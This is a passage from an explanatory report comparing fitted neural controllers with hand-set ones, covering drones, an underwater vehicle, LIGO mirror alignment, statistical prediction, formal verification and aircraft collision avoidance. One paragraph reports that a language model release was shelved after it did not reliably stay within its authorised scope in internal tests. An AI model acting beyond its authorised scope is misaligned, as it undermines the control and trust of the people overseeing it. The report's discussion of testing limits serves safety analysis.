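The policy was more sensitive than the geometric controller to errors in the simulator. Real motors take time to change speed and can produce only limited force. When the researchers added these effects to the test, a policy trained without them missed the path by 86 cm on average. They attribute this to commands that jumped between extremes faster than the motors could follow. The geometric controller, also tuned without the effects, missed by 23 cm. After training with realistic motors, the policy was again slightly more accurate, with an error of 16 cm against the controller's 18 cm.

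Domain randomisation made less difference. When mass, inertia and thrust varied in the test, training or tuning under the same variation raised either controller's average reward by only about 0.2 points. The study included no flights with a real quadrotor.

### An underwater vehicle and an observatory

Chin and colleagues compared ten controllers in 30 test runs each on their simulated underwater vehicle, which had to follow the pipeline at a distance of 1.2 m. The table omits two classical controllers that completed every run but had larger errors than PID.

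| Controller | Completed runs | Error in distance from the pipe |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained with TRPO | 100% | 0.142 m |
| Policy trained with PPO | 100% | 0.146 m |
| Model predictive control, which simulates possible commands ahead | 80% | 0.177 m |
| Small network fitted to copy the PID controller | 100% | 0.211 m |
| PID with hand-tuned gains | 100% | 0.215 m |
| Feedback linearisation, which cancels the modelled forces on the vehicle | 100% | 0.231 m |
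| Policy trained with DDPG | 63% | 0.375 m |
| Policy trained with TD3 | 0% | 0.055 m |

The two best policies had errors about a third smaller than the PID controller's. Chin and colleagues write in their discussion that feedback linearisation is at least as accurate as these policies, but its error was about 60% larger than the policies' errors.

This comparison still has the first of the three biases, because training programs optimised the policies for a score while people tuned the PID gains by hand. Some of the policies' lead may therefore come from the tuning. The vehicle also started about 1.9 m from the pipe, and the PPO policy finished the course in seven seconds, so a fast initial approach mattered a lot. The study used a single training or tuning run for each controller and did not test a real vehicle.

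The network that copied the PID controller performed almost exactly like the original, much as the tank's fitted gain matched the hand-set one.

The four learned policies used the same network size, reward and simulated vehicle, but differed in training algorithm, settings and number of training steps. Their success rates ranged from 0 to 100%. The TD3 policy steered to the corner halfway along the route and stayed there until time ran out. It had followed the first half more closely than any other controller, so it would have ranked first by error alone.

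A learned controller clearly outperformed conventional designs on hardware at the LIGO observatory in Livingston, Louisiana, which detects gravitational waves by using a laser to measure tiny movements of mirrors. Control loops keep the mirrors aligned. Below about 3 Hz, these loops have to counteract ground motion, but between 10 and 30 Hz the angle sensors deliver mostly noise. A controller that reacts to this noise moves the mirrors and can drown out gravitational-wave signals. Stronger correction at low frequencies tends to add noise at higher ones, and conventional designs were no longer improving this tradeoff.

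Buchli, Tracey and colleagues (2025), in *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping*, trained a neural policy for the most difficult of these alignment loops. They built the simulator from measurements of the observatory and varied the strength of ground motion and one property of the mirrors' instability between trials. The reward used three hand-designed filters: one for alignment, one for control action between 8 and 30 Hz, and one for activity above 40 Hz. Each filter produced a score between 0 and 1, and the three scores were multiplied so that a policy could not offset failing one requirement by excelling at another.

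The team then ran the policy on the observatory without further training. In a test of more than ten minutes in December 2024, the policy cut control noise between 10 and 30 Hz to less than a thirtieth of the standard controller's, and to about a hundredth in parts of that band. It corrected low-frequency disturbances about as well as the standard controller did. The team's tests on the instrument totaled well over an hour. This is good evidence of how the policy performs in normal conditions but not in rare ones, and it does not prove stability.

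The standard controller was linear and hand-crafted. Buchli and colleagues also computed linear controllers by optimisation, and in simulation these reduced the predicted noise about as well as the neural policy did. The team considered them unfit for the real observatory because they reacted very aggressively to disturbances and were unstable on their own, outside the loop. Only the neural policy combined low noise with behaviour that the team was willing to try on the instrument.

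### When data are scarce

A simulator can supply 200 million steps of experience, but more steps would not have helped the quadrotor policy that was trained without realistic motors, because every step contained the same error. Records of real events avoid that problem but are usually far fewer, and with few records, fitted values can perform worse than unfitted ones.

The classic evidence comes from psychology and concerns prediction rather than control. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) compared ways of predicting an outcome from a weighted sum of scores. Regression fits the weights by least squares, the method used to get the tank's K of 0.99. Dawes favoured an alternative that needs no fitting. Someone decides whether a higher value of each score predicts a higher or lower outcome, puts all the scores on a common scale, and weights them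 equally.

The table shows how strongly each kind of prediction correlated with the outcome, where 1 would be perfect:

| Outcome | Cases | Scores used | Human judges | Equal weights | Regression, same cases | Regression, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 861 | 11 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of Illinois graduate students | 90 | 10 | 0.33 to 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
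| Later faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | 111 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.38 |

On new cases, equal weights predicted better than regression in both groups of students but clearly worse among the patients. For the Illinois students, regression's correlation fell from 0.69 on the cases used to fit the weights to 0.57 on other cases, because the weights had partly fitted chance patterns in the sample. It did not fall for the 861 patients, which suggests that overfitting explains the difference between the groups.

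This sampling error is easy to calculate for the tank. Suppose the best gain is 1.1 and an experienced operator follows it on average, with commands that typically stray by 0.5. An engineer's guess of K = 1 is wrong by 0.1 however much data arrives. A least-squares fit to three log entries, at errors of 1, 2 and 3, is typically wrong by 0.5/√14, or 0.13, so the guess is better. Three more entries at the same errors reduce the fit's typical mistake to 0.5/√28, or 0.09, which is smaller than the guess's.

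Each additional fitted weight adds sampling error. As a rough rule, fitting k weights to n cases increases the unexplained squared error on new cases by a fraction k/n. The increase is about 11% for ten weights fitted to 90 students, and about 1.3% for eleven weights fitted to 861 patients.

Equal weights have no sampling error, but they are usually not the best weights. They do well because moderate changes in the weights barely change the predictions. In Dawes's example, X and Y are uncorrelated scores, and the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80 even though the relative importance of the scores differs fourfold. The tank's score also changes little near the best gain, and using 0.8 instead of 0.62 makes the score only about 6% worse.

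People still contribute the most important knowledge, which is what to measure and whether each measure should raise or lower the prediction. In earlier work, Dawes and a colleague drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each problem, fixing only whether each weight was positive or negative. For the Oregon ratings, the random weights achieved an average correlation of 0.39, about the same as regression on new cases. The admissions committee, using its own judgement to combine the information, achieved 0.19, though only 23 of the 111 students had committee ratings that could be compared.

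A formula fitted to the judges' own predictions also did better than the judges in every study Dawes tabulated, for example 0.50 against 0.33 for the Illinois judges. One explanation is that the formula keeps a judge's general policy and drops the inconsistency from case to case, much as a gain fitted to an operator's log averages out the operator's random variation. But equal weights did even better, so these judges' views on the relative importance of the predictors added nothing useful.

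Equal weights lose their advantage over regression when there is enough data. According to Dawes, regression needs up to 15 or 20 cases per score to predict new cases better than equal weights do. The results for the patients, with 78 cases per score, and the Illinois students, with 9, fit this rule. The Oregon regression was fitted to half the students, about 18 per score, and still predicted much less accurately than equal weights. Dawes notes that the threshold also depends on how predictable the outcome is and how the scores correlate. Equal weights also require each score to be related to the outcome in a known direction, whatever the other scores are.

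A poor weight makes these predictions somewhat worse, but a poor gain can make a whole control loop unstable, whether the gain was fitted to a few log entries or guessed by an engineer.

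## How far can behaviour be predicted before the system is used?

Before a controller runs a real plant, an engineer can predict its behaviour by calculating it from the parameters, proving that a property holds for every state in a specified set, or testing the controller and extrapolating from the results. For the tank, calculation is enough, because the factor (1 − bK)ⁿ gives every future error. No such formula exists for a network with thousands of weights. A computer can calculate any single run step by step from the weights, but not all possible runs at once. The same difficulty arises with hand-set controllers, in much simpler systems than the tank example suggests.

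### Where calculation stops working

The tank's formula assumes that the valve can carry out any command. Suppose the valve can change the level by at most 1 cm per step. With b = 1 and K = 1, the controller needs eight steps to remove an 8 cm error, while the formula predicts one. If a tap drains 2 cm per step, no gain can hold the level. Engineers say that an actuator at its limit is saturated.

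Saturation is a bigger problem if the controller has an integral term. With K = 0.5, an integral time of five steps and the level again starting 8 cm too low, the level overshoots the mark by 1.7 cm if the valve has no limit and by 4.6 cm if it does. With the limited valve, errors accumulate in the integral term during the slow climb, and the term then keeps the valve fully open after the level has passed the mark. Designers usually stop the accumulation while the actuator is saturated. Engineers can't detect the problem from stability margins, because they calculate those for a loop whose actuator has no limits.

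An engineer can include a fixed delay in the formula, but varying delays are harder to deal with. If level readings travel over a busy data network and each arrives on time, one step late or two steps late, 20 steps allow about 3.5 billion sequences of delays, and each sequence makes the loop behave differently.

Control loops that are stable on their own can also make one another unstable. Suppose two tanks each have a proportional controller with K = 1.5 and b = 1. Either loop alone multiplies its error by −0.5 at every step and soon settles. But suppose each valve also sends half as much water into the other tank. If both tanks start 8 cm too low, each gets 12 cm of water from its own valve and 6 cm from the other, so both end up 10 cm too high. At the next step they are 12.5 cm too low, and the swings keep growing. A model of both tanks together would predict this instability, which an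 engineer would miss by checking each gain separately.

### Settings that are each allowed but fail together

ArduPilot and PX4, two widely used open-source flight control programs for drones, let users adjust many settings, even in flight. Their documentation gives an allowed range for each setting separately. According to *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025), a ground station can change 200 settings in PX4. If each had only two possible values, there would be about 10⁶⁰ combinations. PX4 also limits its pitch settings without accounting for how they depend on one another, so an attacker could sabotage a drone using only commands the program accepts as valid.

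Even three gains depend on one another. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *RouthSearch*, start from a textbook stability condition for a simplified vehicle. Call the gains on the error, the accumulated error and the rate of change P, I and D, and let a₁ and a₂ be constants that describe the vehicle. The loop is stable if P + a₁, D + a₂ and I are all positive and

(P + a₁)(D + a₂) > I

If a₁ and a₂ are both 1, the system is stable for values of the gain I up to 8 when P = 3 and D = 1, but only up to 2 when P = 1 and D = 0. With I = 5, the system is stable in the first case and unstable in the second. Any single upper limit on I will therefore admit unstable combinations or rule out stable ones.

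In simulated flights, the boundary between good and bad gains differed from the one given by this condition and was jagged in places. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to noise, program details and the flight mode, since flying a circle and braking to a stop make different demands. The condition guarantees only that the error eventually disappears. In ArduPilot's Zigzag mode, some low values of P satisfied it but made the drone too slow to do what the mode requires.

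ArduPilot's documented ranges contain about 6 million sets of three gains, and a simulated flight takes hundreds of seconds. Even at 100 seconds per flight, testing every set in one flight mode would take 19 years on a single processor. The researchers' program instead traces the boundary between gains that pass and gains that fail. It fixes P, moves D through its range in small steps, and at each step raises or lowers I until the simulated flight changes between passing and failing. A flight fails if its log shows that the drone broke a rule for the mode. For example, a drone that is returning home must keep climbing while it is below its set return height.

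The researchers compared the traced boundaries with about 7,000 processor-hours of systematic test flights in eight flight modes. On average, 92% of the gain sets the program marked as bad really were bad, and it missed 15% of the bad ones. In 48 hours it found an average of 3,853 bad sets per mode, while an earlier tool that relied largely on random search found 449. The program took its search ranges from the documentation, so a user could have kept every gain within its documented range and still chosen a bad set.

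Han, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Control Parameters Considered Harmful*, searched combinations of 20 ArduPilot settings that affect a drone's angle and rate of rotation. They trained a neural network on records of stable simulated flights to predict the drone's next movement. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidates and keeps the best, then looked for settings with which the network predicted a large deviation. This produced 2,319 suspect combinations, every one of them within the documented ranges. When the researchers flew them in a simulator, 2,036 proved faulty:

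| What went wrong | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Motors at full power could not bring the drone to the commanded state | 968 |
| The program refused the settings before take-off but accepted them in flight | 564 |
| The drone left its planned path | 500 |
| The drone stopped making progress | 2 |
| The drone crashed | 2 |

Nearly half of the failures were cases of saturation. The researchers also confirmed 106 of the faulty combinations on real drones. In one test, a drone flew off its path and kept going after the pilot switched it to landing mode.

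The algorithm searched specifically for bad combinations, so the counts are not failure rates. They show that documented ranges are a weak safeguard, and narrowing the ranges helps only partly. Han and colleagues calculated alternative sets of ranges that balance freedom to choose values against safety. A strict set narrowed eight of the ranges by 10 to 49%, and one of the 28 tested combinations within it was still bad. A looser set contained 236 tested combinations, of which 133 were bad.

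Each of the 20 settings has a name, a documented purpose and a value that a person could choose, but the researchers still needed a fitted neural network to help find out what the settings would do together.

### Proving that the error always shrinks

A proof can cover every starting point without a formula for each run. The usual tool for proving stability is a Lyapunov function, a kind of certificate that assigns a number V to every state of the system. V is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls along every path the system can take. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, compare it to energy, because a system that keeps losing energy must eventually come to rest.

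For the tank, V = e² works. One step turns it into (1 − bK)²e², which is smaller exactly when bK is between 0 and 2. This gives the stability limit from the beginning of the report without following the error through n steps.

A small complication makes the function harder to find. Suppose bK = 0.5 and the level reading arrives one step late. If the level has been 8 cm low for some time, the next errors are 4, 0, −2, −2, −1 and 0. The loop is settling, but e² rises from 0 to 4 along the way, so it is no longer a certificate. One function that works combines the present error x with the previous error y:

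V = 3x² − 2xy + y²

Over the first five steps it falls from 128 to 48, 16, 12, 8 and then 3. A few lines of algebra show that it falls by x² + y²/4 at every step, whatever the starting point.

Computers can find Lyapunov functions for linear loops, in which every quantity is a weighted sum of the others. Checking the stability of such a loop means checking a matrix inequality, as Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) explain in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*. For other systems, they describe constructing a Lyapunov function as hard work that takes skill and experience. Dawson and colleagues add that engineers who designed certificates by hand also needed luck, and that an automatic method for systems described by polynomials scales poorly to larger systems.

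Researchers now often train a second neural network alongside the policy to serve as V. A separate program, the verifier, then checks the finished networks, so the proof doesn't rely on the training and is as valid for fitted values as for hand-set ones.

The verifier must show that V falls for every state in a box, meaning a range for each state variable. A box contains infinitely many states, so the verifier uses bounds on the network's output. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how a leading verifier does this, and the method works on the tiny tank network from the start of this report. That network has one neuron for low levels and one for high levels, and its command equals the error. With b = 1, the next error is therefore always 0, but the verifier must establish this from the weights.

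Suppose the error e, and therefore the command u, can be anywhere from −1 to 3. If the verifier used only these two ranges, it would calculate that the next error, e − u, lies between −4 and 4, because the ranges leave out the fact that a large error comes with a large command.

Alpha-beta-CROWN preserves this connection by enclosing each neuron's bent activation function between two straight lines. For the neuron that handles low levels, the output always lies between 0.75e and 0.75(e + 1). Together with similar bounds for the other neuron, these bounds show that the command is always within 0.75 of the error. The next error therefore lies between −0.75 and 0.75, so every error larger than 0.75 shrinks. To settle the remaining cases, the verifier splits the range at zero. Neither neuron's function bends within either half, so the bounds become exact and show that the next error is 0 throughout.

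Larger networks need many more splits. The program first searches for a counterexample, then tries to bound the whole box in one pass, and then keeps splitting whatever is undecided. A graphics card can process tens of thousands of smaller boxes at once. The result is "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown". An "unknown" can mean that the controller is faulty or that the bounds were too loose to prove a safe controller safe.

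The system must also stay inside the box while V falls, so Li and colleagues have the verifier consider only states where V is below some threshold and prove that, from each one, the next state stays in the box and V drops by at least a fixed fraction. Every run that starts in this region ends at the target. The true safe region may be larger.

The controllers that this method handles are still small. Li and colleagues state no maximum size, but their worked examples of stability have two state variables, and the largest control task they name is a "2D quadrotor", a drone confined to a vertical plane. Six numbers describe the drone's position, tilt and motion, and dividing the range of each into ten pieces gives a million boxes. The quadrotor policy that Kunapuli and colleagues trained receives at least 21 numbers, so the same division would give at least 10²¹ boxes. The verifier reduces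 the work by splitting along the variables that matter most, but each additional variable can still multiply it.

The time needed to verify a network depends on its training as well as its size. Training can reward a network for having tight bounds in addition to good performance. In the 2D quadrotor task, this made the model five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

### A racing car with verified controllers

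Proofs about a network alone, such as those for aircraft collision avoidance, don't cover how the plant responds to the network's commands. In *Case Study* (2020), Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tried to verify a complete closed loop with many inputs. They used a small autonomous racing car with a laser scanner, which measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in 1,081 directions. A neural network turned the measurements into steering commands while the car drove through a hallway with right-angled corners.

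The goal was to prove that the car, starting anywhere in a 20 cm strip in the middle of the hallway, would drive for seven seconds and around one corner without coming within 30 cm of a wall. The verifier divided the strip into pieces and, for each piece, calculated a region containing every position the car could reach.

The team could verify only networks that used far fewer laser rays than the full scanner produces. It verified ten of the twelve networks with 21 rays. With 41 rays, it verified only a network with two layers of 64 units, and it stopped the calculation for 2 of the 100 pieces after 24 hours. It verified no network with 61 rays within the time limit. According to the paper's summary, the tool can handle about 40 rays and layers of 128 units, but no verified network had both.

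The neural network accounted for about 5 to 20% of the computing time, and most of the rest went into analysing the car and its surroundings. Near a corner, for example, a ray may hit either of two walls, and the verifier has to follow each possibility separately. Verifying a hand-set controller that used the same rays would have required much of this work too.

The team then drove the real car in a hallway with the same dimensions as the model, testing each of the twelve 21-ray networks ten times with most reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them uncovered. The ten verified networks crashed in 10 of 100 runs with the surfaces covered and in 36 of 100 with them uncovered. One verified network crashed in all ten of its uncovered runs, while one of the two unverified networks completed 18 of its 20 runs.

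The proofs were correct for the model, but the model assumed that every ray returns the distance to a wall. When a shiny surface deflects a ray, the scanner registers open space. The researchers reproduced similar crashes in simulation by deleting five rays near the corner, but they could not train a network that coped with such faults. A proof can allow for disturbances within stated limits, as Li and colleagues show, but only if someone has thought of the disturbance and a verifier can handle it.

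### How much a clean test record proves

Testing on the real system requires neither a formula nor a model. If a controller fails in a fraction p of its runs, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 3,000 runs and a failure rate of 0.1%, that chance is about 5%. After 3,000 runs without a failure, an engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly 3/n. A single failure in the 3,000 runs raises the limit to about 0.16%.

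In the underwater study by Chin and colleagues, the hand-tuned PID controller and the two best policies each completed all 30 of their runs. By the rule of three, each one's failure rate is below about 10% with 95% confidence. This bound is the same for a controller with 18 hand-set gains as for a neural network. To show at the same confidence that a controller fails less than once in a million runs, an engineer would need about three million runs without a failure.

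The runs also have to be independent, with fresh conditions each time. Repeating an identical simulation 3,000 times gives no more information than running it once. A deliberate search like the one by Han and colleagues can find failures much faster than random trials. If it finds none, however, the rule of three doesn't apply, because the search did not sample conditions as they occur in use.

Even if the runs are independent, the limit holds only for conditions like those tested. Any number of clean runs in a hallway without shiny surfaces would have left the effect of reflections unknown.

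### Equal scores, different behaviour

A fitted system's behaviour can be hard to predict in conditions its data doesn't cover. The tank operator's log contains errors of 1, 2 and 3, all from times when the level was too low. If a program fits the two-neuron network to this log, the neuron for high levels never becomes active, so the log doesn't determine its outgoing weight. With a weight of −1, 0 or 1, the network would match the log equally well and pass every test with a low tank. When the tank is too full, the network drains it if the weight is −1, does nothing if it is 0, and adds more water if it is 1. The fitted gain of 0.99 doesn't have this problem, because the formula u = Ke applies the same gain above and below the mark.

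D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, used the term "underspecification" for cases where many different models score equally well on the same data. They trained the same kinds of models repeatedly, changing only the random numbers used in training. The image classifiers did almost equally well on ordinary test pictures but differed much more on blurred or otherwise degraded ones. Models that detect eye disease likewise diverged on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

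They also gave an example with only two named parameters, the rate at which an infection spreads and the time for which people stay infectious. Early in an epidemic, cases grow at a rate equal to the spreading rate minus the reciprocal of the infectious time. A spreading rate of 0.5 per day with 4 infectious days gives growth of 0.25 per day, and so does a rate of 0.35 with 10 days. Both models fit the early case numbers equally well, but in the standard epidemic equations about 15% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 36% in the second. A model with few parameters can therefore still be underspecified if different parameter values fit the data equally well.

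The racing car shows how large the effect can be in a closed loop. Ivanov and colleagues trained three networks of the same size with the same algorithm and number of rays. The networks completed 9, 9 and 10 of ten runs each in the covered hallway, but 0, 2 and 8 in the uncovered one.

Hand-set gains can also pass one test and fail another. In the 2025 drone study, 20,477 of the tested gain sets failed in ArduPilot's Circle mode and 36,584 failed in its Brake mode. If Wang and colleagues used the same grid of gains for both modes, as their comparison implies, at least 16,107 sets flew the circle correctly but could not brake properly. An engineer can still use the stability condition to see which gains are likely to be close to the stability limit.

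Developers of large language models have no comparable condition, and the desired behaviour is hard to state as a property that a verifier could check, so they depend mainly on testing the trained model. The Wall Street Journal reported that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of its language model GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). One such failure shows that a model can behave this way, while successful runs only give evidence that it does so rarely under the test conditions.

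## What changed when aircraft collision avoidance moved from hand-written rules to computed tables and neural networks?

Airliners carry a backup to air traffic control that tells pilots to climb or descend if another aircraft comes dangerously close. The older system, TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), follows hand-written rules. Its designated successor, ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), looks up its advice in a table that an optimiser computed from a model and a list of penalties. The tables for the drone version, ACAS Xu, take up so much memory that researchers have fitted neural networks to approximate them.

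### How TCAS decides to alert

TCAS sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and works out their distance and altitude from the replies. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, a 2010 MIT Lincoln Laboratory report by Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, describes the two tests that another aircraft, the intruder, must meet before TCAS tells the pilot to manoeuvre.

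For the range test, TCAS divides an intruder's distance by its closing speed and checks whether the resulting time is below a threshold, which is usually larger at high altitude. An intruder 20,000 ft away and closing at 800 ft per second, for example, is 25 seconds away. Simple division fails for slow approaches. An intruder 1,000 ft away and closing at 10 ft per second seems to be 100 seconds away, but a slight turn could make it dangerous much sooner. TCAS therefore uses the time until the intruder enters a safety buffer around the aircraft, and counts it as zero if the intruder is already inside.

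For the altitude test, TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines and checks whether the two aircraft will be too close vertically during the period when they might also be close horizontally.

If the intruder meets both tests, TCAS calculates what would happen if the pilot climbed or descended. It assumes that the pilot reacts after 5 seconds, accelerates at a quarter of g and then holds 1,500 ft per minute. With 25 seconds left, that moves the aircraft by about 460 ft. Suppose both aircraft are level and the intruder is 200 ft higher. Descending would leave them 660 ft apart, while climbing would take the aircraft through the intruder's altitude and leave them 260 ft apart, so TCAS chooses the descent. It then selects the mildest instruction that provides enough separation. "Do not climb" would leave the aircraft 200 ft apart, so if the required minimum were 400 ft, TCAS would tell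 the pilot to descend.

### Why the rules became hard to change

Anyone can do that calculation by hand, but the complete logic is much harder to follow because engineers added rules and parameters to handle sensor errors, differences in how pilots respond, several intruders at once, and advice that needs strengthening or reversing. According to the 2010 report, the logic contains heuristic rules "whose justification has been lost". The rules were still in the specification, so engineers could work out what TCAS would do in a given encounter, but if they didn't know why a rule existed, they couldn't tell what would go wrong without it.

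Kochenderfer and colleagues mention that a recent attempt to correct how TCAS handled the period of possible horizontal conflict had unexpected effects on other parts of the logic. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that TCAS version 7.1 took nearly six years to develop and validate, though it contained only a small number of changes.

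The rules also depended on assumptions about pilots. In 2002, two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen, Germany. TCAS had told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. TCAS did not reverse its advice to the second crew. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, who were developing the successor to TCAS, write in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012) that a reversal would have prevented the collision. Engineers later changed the logic to cover this situation, but the three researchers argued that coping with the full range of pilot behaviour required a different kind of design.

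### Computing the best advice

ACAS X treats an encounter as a Markov decision process. This kind of model consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads to each possible next state, and the penalty for each step. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so earlier history matters only if the state includes it. For collision avoidance, a state can include the aircraft's relative altitude, their vertical speeds, the time left before a possible collision and the current advisory. The actions are the advisories, including no advisory.

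Dynamic programming finds the best action for every state by working backwards from the moment of closest approach. For each action, it calculates

expected cost = cost of the action now + probability-weighted average of the lowest costs in the next states

and it keeps the action with the lowest result.

A small grid shows how this works. Its rows are 100 ft apart. Ending in the intruder's row has a penalty of 100, and ending in any other row has none. Without an advisory, the aircraft stays in its row with probability 0.5 and drifts up or down one row with probability 0.25 each. An advisory has a penalty of 8 per step and moves the aircraft one row in the advised direction with probability 0.8; otherwise the aircraft stays in its row.

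One step before closest approach, an aircraft at the intruder's altitude has an expected cost of 0.5 × 100 = 50 with no advisory and 8 + 0.2 × 100 = 28 with a climb. If it is 100 ft above the intruder, the expected cost is 0.25 × 100 = 25 with no advisory and 8 with a climb. The calculation for two steps before closest approach uses the lower cost at each altitude, 28 or 8. At the intruder's altitude, the expected cost is then 0.5 × 28 + 0.5 × 8 = 18 with no advisory and 8 + 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 28 = 20 with a climb.

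| Altitude relative to intruder | Two steps before | One step before | Closest approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ft above | No advisory (2) | No advisory (0) | 0 |
| 100 ft above | Climb (9.6) | Climb (8) | 0 |
| Same altitude | No advisory (18) | Climb or descend (28) | 100 |
| 100 ft below | Descend (9.6) | Descend (8) | 0 |
| 200 ft below | No advisory (2) | No advisory (0) | 0 |

Two steps before reaching the intruder, an aircraft 100 ft above it should climb at once, but one at the same altitude should wait, because half the time it will drift off the intruder's altitude without any advice.

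Kochenderfer and colleagues found the same pattern in 2012 in a larger, though still simplified, model. Their plot of the best action for each altitude and time had a notch in the alert region where the aircraft were at nearly the same altitude. There the optimiser delayed the alert until it was clearer which aircraft would end up higher, which avoids some unnecessary alerts and some advice that would later need reversing. The delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, because TCAS doesn't have one.

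The system waits because of the costs and probabilities, not because of a hand-written rule, and changing one cost can remove this behaviour. If an advisory in the small grid has a cost of 4 instead of 8, climbing at once has an expected cost of 12, compared with 14 for waiting.

In 2012, a realistic model needed up to 10 million states. Computing the table took about ten minutes on a desktop computer, and the result was about 300 MB. Each entry is the expected cost of one action in one state, but a reader who sees an 18 can't tell why waiting is best without repeating the comparison. The 2010 report had warned that an engineer might not be able to understand computed logic directly, and that people would then need confidence in the method that generated it.

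### Tuning the costs

The optimiser computes the table, but people choose most of its objective. Holland and colleagues list penalties for a near collision and for starting, strengthening or reversing an alert, along with a small reward for ending an alert. In nine rounds over fifteen months, their team adjusted these penalties, recomputed the table and simulated the result.

The first round showed that a table can perform badly even when it is optimal for its stated penalties. In one simulated encounter, the system reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The team raised the penalty for a first reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite. It also added a penalty that grew with the difference between the advised and current vertical speeds, which favoured milder advice.

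| Compared with TCAS | Early rounds | Ninth round |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals | Nearly five times as many (first round) | About two-thirds fewer |
| Advice to cross the intruder's altitude | 54% more (first round) | 53% fewer |
| Disruptive instructions to climb or descend | More (first three rounds) | 28% fewer |

The main safety measure is the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near collision with the system, including any the system causes, divided by the probability without it. A near collision means passing within 100 ft vertically and 500 ft horizontally. In millions of simulated encounters, the risk ratio was 3.60% for TCAS and 1.48% for the ninth version of ACAS X. All nine versions were substantially safer than TCAS by this measure, so the tuning mainly made the advice more acceptable to pilots and air traffic control.

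The alert figures are less certain. Holland and colleagues report a reduction in all alerts of 59% in one place and 50% in another. They measured it by replaying more than 100,000 recorded encounters in which TCAS had alerted. This choice favours ACAS X because it leaves out encounters where TCAS did not alert but ACAS X might have.

The nearly six years for TCAS 7.1 included validating a finished revision, whereas the fifteen months produced a prototype for a flight test, so the two periods are not directly comparable. The comparison still supports the narrower claim that when the simulated advice was bad, the team could change a cost and recompute the whole table without tracing the effects through hundreds of rules.

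An optimiser can't allow for situations that its model leaves out. The 2012 version issued 38% more advisories than TCAS when aircraft were approaching parallel runways, where they fly close together on purpose. Kochenderfer and colleagues explain that their model did not include these approaches because they pose little risk unless someone makes a mistake. By 2013, the developers had built a separate table for these approaches, which a pilot can apply to a selected aircraft while the general table covers all others.

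### Checking 648 billion situations

In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) searched a later version of the airliner table for unsafe advice. For each advisory, they derived a formula for the positions and speeds at which a pilot who follows it will avoid a near collision. They proved these formulas correct with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. Another program then compared the formulas with the table's advice at all 648.6 billion combinations of grid values.

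If the pilot took 3 seconds to respond, then in 97.7% of cases either the table's advice was provably safe or no available advisory was. In the other 2.3%, about 15 billion cases, the table's advice did not meet the safety condition but another advisory did.

In one of these cases, the intruder is 4,000 ft away and 1,200 ft higher, and the two aircraft are closing horizontally at 180 ft per second. The pilot is climbing at 3,000 ft per minute and the intruder is descending at the same rate. If both continued, the pilot's aircraft would pass about 1,000 ft above the intruder. The table's advisory, however, is "do not climb". The pilot levels off, and about 20 seconds later the intruder descends into the aircraft's path. Jeannin and colleagues traced the advisory mainly to inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing in the table, and the developers began improving that part of the system.

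The 2.3% is not a collision rate, because the formulas require an advisory to remain safe even if the pilot follows it forever, while ACAS X updates its advice every second and would often have corrected itself. The analysis could also have missed unsafe advice, since it assumed perfect sensors and aircraft that never turn, and checked only the grid points, not the values ACAS X interpolates between them. The formulas don't depend on how the advice was produced, so engineers can use them again whenever they change the costs and compute a new table.

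### Fitting networks to the drone tables

ACAS Xu can also advise a drone to turn. Its horizontal logic issues either "clear of conflict", which requires no manoeuvre, or an advisory to make a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The advisory depends on seven quantities: the intruder's distance, direction and relative heading, both aircraft's speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

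The optimiser's original output for these turns took up hundreds of gigabytes. The developers removed points where the scores changed smoothly, which left 120 million states with five scores each, or more than 2 GB. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, wanted a version small enough for existing certified aircraft computers, and considered less than 120 MB sufficient. They trained a neural network to reproduce the scores, so its parameters were fitted to a computed table that depended on hand-set costs.

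Small errors in a network's scores can change its advice. If the table gives a left turn 10.0 and a right turn 9.8, with higher scores being better, a network that outputs 9.85 and 9.95 is off by just 0.15 on each but recommends the opposite turn. Julian and colleagues therefore used a loss with extra penalties for underrating the best advisory or overrating any other. This raised the network's agreement with the table from 72–74% to 90–94% in states where the table's advisory is a turn.

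The single network needed only 2.4 MB but took 50 times as long as the table to produce an answer. The researchers replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation. Only one has to run for a given state. They then simulated 10 million encounters:

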